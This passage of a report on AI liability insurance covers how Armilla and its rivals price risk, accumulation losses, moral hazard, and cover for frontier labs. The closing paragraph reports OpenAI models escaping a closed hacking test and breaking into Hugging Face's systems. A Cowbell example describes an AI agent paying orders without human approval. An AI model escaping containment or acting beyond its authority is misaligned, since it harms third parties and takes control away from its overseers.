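An insurer can establish the claim rate only from actual claims. If claims arrive independently, it needs about 100 of them to know the rate to within roughly 20% either way. In the example, where each customer is expected to make one claim per year, that means insuring 100 similar customers for a year. If claims are ten times rarer, the insurer needs 1,000 customers.

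The calculation also leaves out the policy's trigger. If Armilla expected the chatbot to make errors 1% of the time and it does, the chatbot has not underperformed, and on the strict reading the insurers owe nothing. The price then depends on how likely the model is to get worse, how much worse it will get, and how long it will run before anyone notices. Robustness tests give some indication of the first two. The third depends more on the customer's monitoring, which is a good reason to read the customer's governance documents.

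Lawsuits provide limited evidence of the claim rate. At the launch, Armilla cited researchers at George Washington University who had counted more than 150 American lawsuits over AI incidents in five years. Nobody knows how many errors led to those cases, and companies settle many complaints before anyone sues. The rate is also changing quickly. According to a report produced with Armilla's rival Testudo and quoted in The Royal Gazette, American lawsuits related to generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025. Wider use of AI must explain some of that growth, but an insurer that relied on the early figures could badly underprice its policies.

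Gemma Galdon-Clavell, who runs Armilla's audit partner Eticas, doubts that early tests show enough about the harm a system might cause later. "A good engine does not guarantee that a car is safe," she told Dawson in their interview. She wants auditors to measure how it affects people once it is in use, which would also give insurers better evidence on claims.

Public incident records also have gaps. Leung and colleagues describe a companion study, *Coverage Without Casualties?*, which matched the same 55 threats to 3,054 AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Model drift had seven affirmative codes from insurers but no recorded incidents. Deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat, had three affirmative codes. Such records probably undercount drift, because a gradual decline rarely makes the news, so the lack of recorded incidents does not necessarily count against Armilla, whose policy developed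 around declining performance. The records also do not measure what an incident costs.

No paid claim under Armilla's liability policy appears to be public. Leung and colleagues found no published loss history for any of the AI products they studied. Armilla's policy was only about a year old at the time, and liability claims can take years to settle, so the lack of a known payout is weak evidence that the policy does not pay. But without one, outsiders cannot compare Armilla's predictions with its results.

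### One fault, many claims

Insurers could face large losses even if they price each customer's risk correctly, because many companies build on language models from the same few providers. A faulty update could harm all of a provider's customers at once. Insurers call this accumulation risk. If 100 policyholders rely on one faulty model and each loses $5 million, the total loss is $500 million.

Suppose each of the 100 has a 1% chance of a $5 million loss in a given year. The expected total is $5 million whether or not they share a model. If they fail independently, the chance of five or more losses, costing at least $25 million, is about 1 in 300. If they all depend on one model and fail together, there is a 1 in 100 chance of losing $500 million.

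Without Armilla's limit of US$5 million per model, the same 100 customers could claim up to US$2.5 billion under their overall limits. But the per-model limit seems to apply to each customer separately. Armilla has announced no equivalent of the warranty's combined cap for all the buyers of one model. Its insurers may have set one in the binder, which is not public.

Leung and colleagues consider dependence on a few models the only new problem that AI poses for insurability. A bad model update, like a hurricane, can cause many claims at once. Insurers can measure a hurricane's strength and relate it to the damage, but they have no agreed scale for the severity of a bad update. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers the combined losses across insurers' customers. They predict that insurers will respond first by lowering limits for failures at a model provider or by excluding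 them. Customers could then lose cover for the failures they are least able to prevent.

In a February 2026 report, Armilla and the reinsurance broker Lockton Re warned that a fault in a widely used model could disrupt many organisations. They acknowledged "limited visibility so far" into AI's long-term risks, according to Business Insurance's *Adapting to AI may create exposures*.

### Armilla's rivals

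AIUC, which also audits AI systems, advertises a limit of $50 million, twice Armilla's. Leung and colleagues gave AIUC affirmative codes for 44 threats, compared with 30 for Armilla. Most of the difference comes from ten threats involving "skills", which are add-ons that give AI agents new abilities. None of the insurers had yet updated its wording specifically for those threats, so much of AIUC's lead is due to broad language.

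Testudo, another Lloyd's coverholder, starts by scanning American court data to see where liability is arising. It asks customers about their business, their use of AI and the provider of their underlying model. Its chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told Ross (2026) that it could produce a quote within an hour, which leaves little time for a technical test. But Testudo is studying the claim rate, which Armilla's tests cannot measure. It had affirmative codes for 22 threats.

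Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that emerged in October 2026 with $10 million in seed funding, measures a customer's AI agents again whenever their model, tools or data change, since a single test before the policy begins would miss those changes. According to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026), Harbor also blocks decisions that break the customer's rules and insures the risk that remains. Armilla's founders split their company in 2024 to avoid combining controls with insurance, but Harbor believes an insurer has every reason to make the controls work because it pays for the losses.

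Cowbell's policy for small American businesses, launched in November 2026, covers the customer's own losses as well as other people's claims. Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, gives the example of an AI agent that pays cancelled orders without human approval. The six kinds of loss that Armilla covers involve third parties and regulators, so a company would probably recover nothing if its agent wasted only the company's own money. An agent exceeding its authority can also trigger Cowbell's policy, even if the agent's accuracy has not fallen.

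Established insurers are adding AI coverage to policies that companies already buy. CFC, following Beazley, added it to its intellectual-property policy in September 2026 (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). A customer with one modest AI system may need only an extra clause in an existing policy, and Armilla could find that harder to compete with than another start-up.

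## Can insurance make AI safer, as Armilla's leaders argue?

Philip Dawson, who was Armilla's head of AI policy at the start of 2026, argues that insurance can prevent AI failures as well as pay for them, because a company that wants cover must first test and control its AI. Armilla sells the cover, so it gains if customers and governments believe him. Precedents in fire and workplace safety support his argument, but the precedent in cybersecurity counts against it. Armilla's policies are also far too small to influence the companies that build the most powerful models.

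### Ramakrishnan's case for insurance

Karthik Ramakrishnan built AI applications with Yoshua Bengio between 2017 and 2019. In a 2025 interview for the Casualty Actuarial Society, he told Drabik that he started thinking about the problem when clients pointed out that the systems made mistakes. AI systems are probabilistic, so they produce likely answers and will sometimes be wrong. Ramakrishnan still expected companies to automate many of their processes. Friends in insurance told him that insurers would then have to rethink how they underwrite a company, because AI would be a new source of familiar losses.

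He also worries about a "domino effect", in which one system's mistake becomes the next system's input. In his example, an AI system adds a zero to a $10,000 insurance claim and other systems process it as $100,000. Even if each of ten systems in a sequence is right 99% of the time, the whole chain is right only about 90% of the time, assuming that the errors are independent and no later step catches them.

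Ramakrishnan concludes that companies need to measure the risk and pass it on to an insurer. His premises support measuring it, but a company could deal with many such errors more cheaply by having a person check large payments. His example also fits Armilla's liability policy badly, because the policy covers claims by other people, while the company that overpays the claim loses its own money.

Nor does a need for insurance imply that insurance will make the systems fail less often. Dawson makes that further claim.

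### Dawson's argument

In February 2026, Dawson and Wahl drew on the paper that Bogen and Park had submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Bogen and Park argued that private insurance could be an alternative way to govern AI. Insurers choose what to cover, on what terms, and which precautions a customer must take to stay covered, and those choices would influence how companies build and use AI.

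Dawson and Wahl's version runs as follows:

1. Insurers ask for evidence of governance, technical tests and safeguards.
2. They offer better prices and terms to companies with good evidence.
3. Companies improve their controls to get the cover.

Armilla seems to turn down companies with poor evidence. Armilla AI's *From Paper Policies to Real Oversight* (2026) recounts a panel held by Mozilla Ventures, which has invested in Armilla. On the panel, Dawson said that applications for AI insurance had failed because the applicants' governance and monitoring were too thin, not because their models were inherently unsafe. Many companies could not say where they used AI, who was responsible for it or how they would detect an incident.

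The quality of the evidence is a harder problem. A company can follow a management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, which Dawson and Wahl cite, and still have a bad model. On the Mozilla panel, Dawson complained that most assessments check whether processes exist, not whether systems perform acceptably. The panel called relying on such certificates as a shield "certification washing". Gemma Galdon-Clavell of Eticas told Dawson that standards should set limits on actual harm. For language models in education, her firm has suggested keeping unidentified cases of harm or drift below 2%.

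Ordinary security checks may not fill the gap either. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Hinton (2026) reports Erin Kenneally's claim that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally has an interest in that figure because her company, DLTASKOP, wants to supply underwriters with evidence on AI risk.

On the techUK panel that Buckley summarised, Dawson mainly asked for common methods of evaluating AI systems that both auditors and insurers could use. Standards exist for running an organisation, but methods for testing the systems themselves vary between initiatives. The panellists jointly asked for incident reporting as well, which Lukasz Szpruch had pressed for, and for ways to verify that a system still meets the standard after it changes. Common methods would also make Armilla's underwriting cheaper, but governments shouldn't refuse them for that reason.

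Dawson supported testing before Armilla offered its liability policy. In undated answers collected in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Philip Dawson*, he said that many companies bought AI products without assessing them and that independent tests should be part of procurement. Armilla stood to gain from that advice too, since it sold such tests.

### Would companies improve to get cover?

A lower premium is a weak incentive. In the earlier example of a chatbot with 1 million conversations a year, insurers needed to charge about $83,000. If better controls cut the chatbot's errors by a fifth and the insurers passed on the whole saving, the premium would fall by about $17,000 a year, which would not be enough to pay for an engineer.

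A refusal to insure can matter much more. If a bank will sign a $2 million contract only with an insured vendor, a vendor that Armilla turns down could lose the contract, which gives it a strong reason to fix its governance. In that case the bank applies the pressure, and Armilla decides which vendors pass.

That works only if the vendor cannot find a less demanding insurer. Szpruch told the techUK panel that companies buying cyber insurance often chose insurers that applied little scrutiny. Armilla already competes with firms that ask for less, including Testudo. Szpruch also doubted that underwriting based on trends in litigation data would encourage safer systems.

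There is little direct evidence that insurance has made Armilla's clients safer. In the panellists' written answers, Armilla said that it had declined applicants with immature controls in risky uses, and that it often refers such companies to advisers, lawyers or suppliers of governance software. A refusal need not be permanent, but neither this account nor the one from the Mozilla panel names a company that changed its practice and then got cover. The customers in Armilla's testimonials talk about sales. The claim that insurance has improved anyone's AI therefore rests on Armilla's general description of its own work.

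Armilla selects companies that are already careful, so a good safety record among its policyholders wouldn't prove that insurance makes AI safer. One applicant's test results from before and after Armilla refused it coverage would be more convincing, and Armilla could publish them without naming the applicant.

### Fire codes and factory inspectors

Insurers have improved safety before. Gregory Allen gives several examples in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. It still drafts model safety codes, and insurers grade how rigorously each community enforces its codes and set premiums accordingly. Car insurers paid for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, founded in 1959,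 whose crash tests have influenced car design for decades.

Cristian Trout adds the example of workers' compensation in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026). After American laws in the 1910s made employers clearly responsible for workers' injuries, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into workplaces, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Trout works for AIUC, Armilla's rival, so he too has an interest in the conclusion.

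Governments were involved in most of these improvements, so insurers can't take all the credit. Fire codes have legal force only after a state or city adopts them. Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927, and nearly every other state followed. No comparable law requires companies to insure their AI, so Dawson is relying on customers' demands instead of the legal requirements used in those cases.

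### Insurers are mostly leaving

Many large insurers, by contrast, are trying to exclude AI losses from corporate policies. CSIS cites a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that by April 2026 American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to do this. More than 60 insurance groups had filed requests. W.R. Berkley's proposed wording excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover just because a plaintiff's lawyer mentions AI in the complaint.

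The 80% figure counts requests, not policies. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. But in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, Lucas (2026) found exclusions spreading through general liability and professional policies in November. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, Saini (2026) reported that John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, had warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

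Allen calls this regulation by withdrawal. It is nearly the opposite of what Dawson describes, because a blanket exclusion treats careful and careless companies alike and gives neither a reason to improve. But it helps Armilla's sales a lot, because a company that loses AI cover under its main policy has to buy it elsewhere. Armilla can then ask that company for evidence.

Allen uses the Berliner criteria, nine tests of insurability that a Swiss Re actuary published in 1982, to explain the withdrawal. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applied them to generative AI in October 2025. AI failed three outright and met only one comfortably. Two of the failures were the maximum possible loss, because one faulty model could harm thousands of customers at once, and information asymmetry, because a company knows far more about its AI than its insurer does. Allen gives the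 third as average loss in one place and loss frequency in another. The average is hard to estimate because losses from false AI content have ranged from C$812 for Air Canada to $25 million for the engineering firm Arup, which fell for a deepfake of its executives.

Armilla's tests directly address information asymmetry. Its coverage limits cap losses only for insurers, since the customer bears any loss above the limit.

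Allen profiles Armilla alongside Munich Re, Testudo and AIUC, and considers their products promising but "boutique", partly because of their low coverage limits. He points out that insurers find it easier to cover companies that control their own models. AXA XL's 2024 AI extension to its cyber policy, for example, excluded companies that only used services such as ChatGPT. Armilla, however, insures users of other companies' AI. It can test what these customers have built, but it presumably has no more access than other outsiders to the inner workings of another company's model.

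The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the alarm about insurability is exaggerated. In May 2026 they noted that existing policies were paying some AI claims, and they expected a dedicated market to develop, as one had for cyber risk. Allen accepts that recent launches give their view some support.

### The cyber precedent

A market for AI insurance could grow without making AI any safer. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to become an ordinary business purchase. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff studied its record in 2025 and, according to CSIS, found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced their security requirements inconsistently, and routinely reimbursed ransoms, which arguably helped to finance more attacks. Allen attributes these failures to insurers never acquiring the tools to verify their customers' controls.

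Liability insurers can also save money by hiding a problem. Trout describes cases in which lawyers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company because the findings might have proved negligence. The insurer was then less likely to lose in court, but the company learned less about how to prevent the next attack.

Allen's "never" is too strong. Trout notes that cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously and agree on requiring certain controls, such as multi-factor authentication. They adopted these practices late, whereas Armilla began with technical tests. Competitors that skip such tests could still undercut its prices.

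Allen wants governments to license independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check AI systems against measurable standards. Connecticut has passed a law creating a voluntary pilot with up to five of them, starting in July 2027. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea, paid for Allen's paper. The law professor Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks once shopped for favourable credit ratings. He prefers scrutiny by firms with capital at stake. Armilla's arrangement partly meets his objection, because its insurers lose money if its assessments are too lenient.

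### When insurance makes companies careless

Insurance can make a company less careful because someone else will pay for its mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) covers this problem most fully for AI. Trout did the research before he joined AIUC and without its funding, and he thanks Dawson for helpful conversations.

Trout starts with how careful a company would be without insurance. Being insured makes the company less careful, an effect called moral hazard, while the insurer's inspections, conditions and prices make it more careful. Insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

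Suppose a $100,000 safeguard would prevent $150,000 of expected claims. An uninsured company would buy it, but a fully insured company with a fixed premium would not, because the insurer would get the saving. If the insurer checks for the safeguard and cuts the premium by $150,000, the insured company would buy it too, but nobody would be safer than they were without insurance.

Insurance can bring a real gain in safety only if the company was too careless to begin with. Trout finds less room for such a gain with small risks and product accidents, because a company whose product harms its customers will lose business anyway. Many of the failures Armilla insures are of this kind, such as a chatbot that misleads a retailer's shoppers. If Trout is right, Armilla mostly covers risks where insurance does the least to improve safety.

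Small vendors are an important exception. A start-up with $2 million in assets can't lose more than $2 million, even if its model causes $10 million of damage. Such a company, which lawyers call judgment-proof, has too little reason to prevent the other $8 million of harm. Armilla's limit of US$5 million per model would cover part of that gap and give its insurers a reason to care about preventing the harm. Young companies also tend to neglect unlikely disasters, and an outside underwriter may notice risks that an optimistic founder misses.

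Trout argues that even crude pricing has some effect, because a company that deploys more AI will pay more for insurance. This discourages companies from using AI but doesn't reward them for using it carefully.

### Catastrophes and the frontier labs

The same problem is much larger for frontier labs, the few companies that build the most advanced models. In an invented example, a lab with $10 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. A safety measure that costs $200 million a year would halve that chance.

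| Who would have to pay for the damage | Expected yearly saving from the measure |
|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $500 million |
| The lab, up to its $10 billion in assets | $50 million |
| An insurer with a $25 million limit | $125,000 |

The measure is well worth its cost to society, but the lab has no financial reason to adopt it, and it would make little difference to an insurer on Armilla's terms. An insurer responsible for the whole $100 billion would insist on it.

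No insurer offers anything close to that. According to CSIS, OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, 12 times Armilla's maximum. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds, 60 times Armilla's maximum. Trout puts the worldwide cost of NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack, at about $10 billion, 400 times Armilla's maximum. Armilla's policies suit companies that sell or use AI applications. In February, it described its customers as mid-sized and larger firms with complex systems.

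The labs can also insure themselves, as Dawson and Wahl acknowledge. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A captive may make financial sense, but it can do little to restrain the company that owns it.

Trout would prefer the labs to form a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. Each lab would then have a reason to watch the others. He thinks insurers can price rare disasters if they knowingly cover them. In the 1970s, American nuclear insurers estimated that serious incidents happened about once in 400 years of reactor operation, which was roughly right, whereas the estimate in a government report was once in 20,000 years. If the labs didn't cooperate, governments could make catastrophe cover compulsory.

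Bengio, an investor in Armilla, has also called for compulsory liability insurance like that for nuclear power. Allen replies that the United States has only about a hundred commercial reactors, all in known locations and overseen by one regulator, while companies have built AI into millions of business processes. This is a stronger objection to insuring every user of AI than to Trout's plan, which would cover only a few developers.

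Insurance for ordinary businesses could in theory influence the labs indirectly, if insurers charged more for applications built on less reliable models. The labs' contracts weaken that pressure. OpenAI's standard business terms, for example, limit what it owes a customer to the previous 12 months' fees, with exceptions for some copyright claims. Insurers may weaken the pressure further by excluding failures at model providers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) advises them to do so for now, on the grounds that the combined losses are uninsurable. The report has co-authors from AIUC, large insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, but none from Armilla. It calls for a mutual insurer for developers, catastrophe bonds and government backstops to cover the largest losses. A backstop could create moral hazard of its own if the government charged too little for it.

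Dawson told the Armilla AI audience at Mozilla's event that by 2030 "the biggest topic will be incident response and systemic risks". That shift may come sooner. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a closed test of their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no contract with OpenAI. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of what the models had done and for $100 million of computing power to strengthen the wider community's defences. That sum is four times the maximum payout of an Armilla policy. OpenAI had agreed to neither request when Allen wrote his paper.
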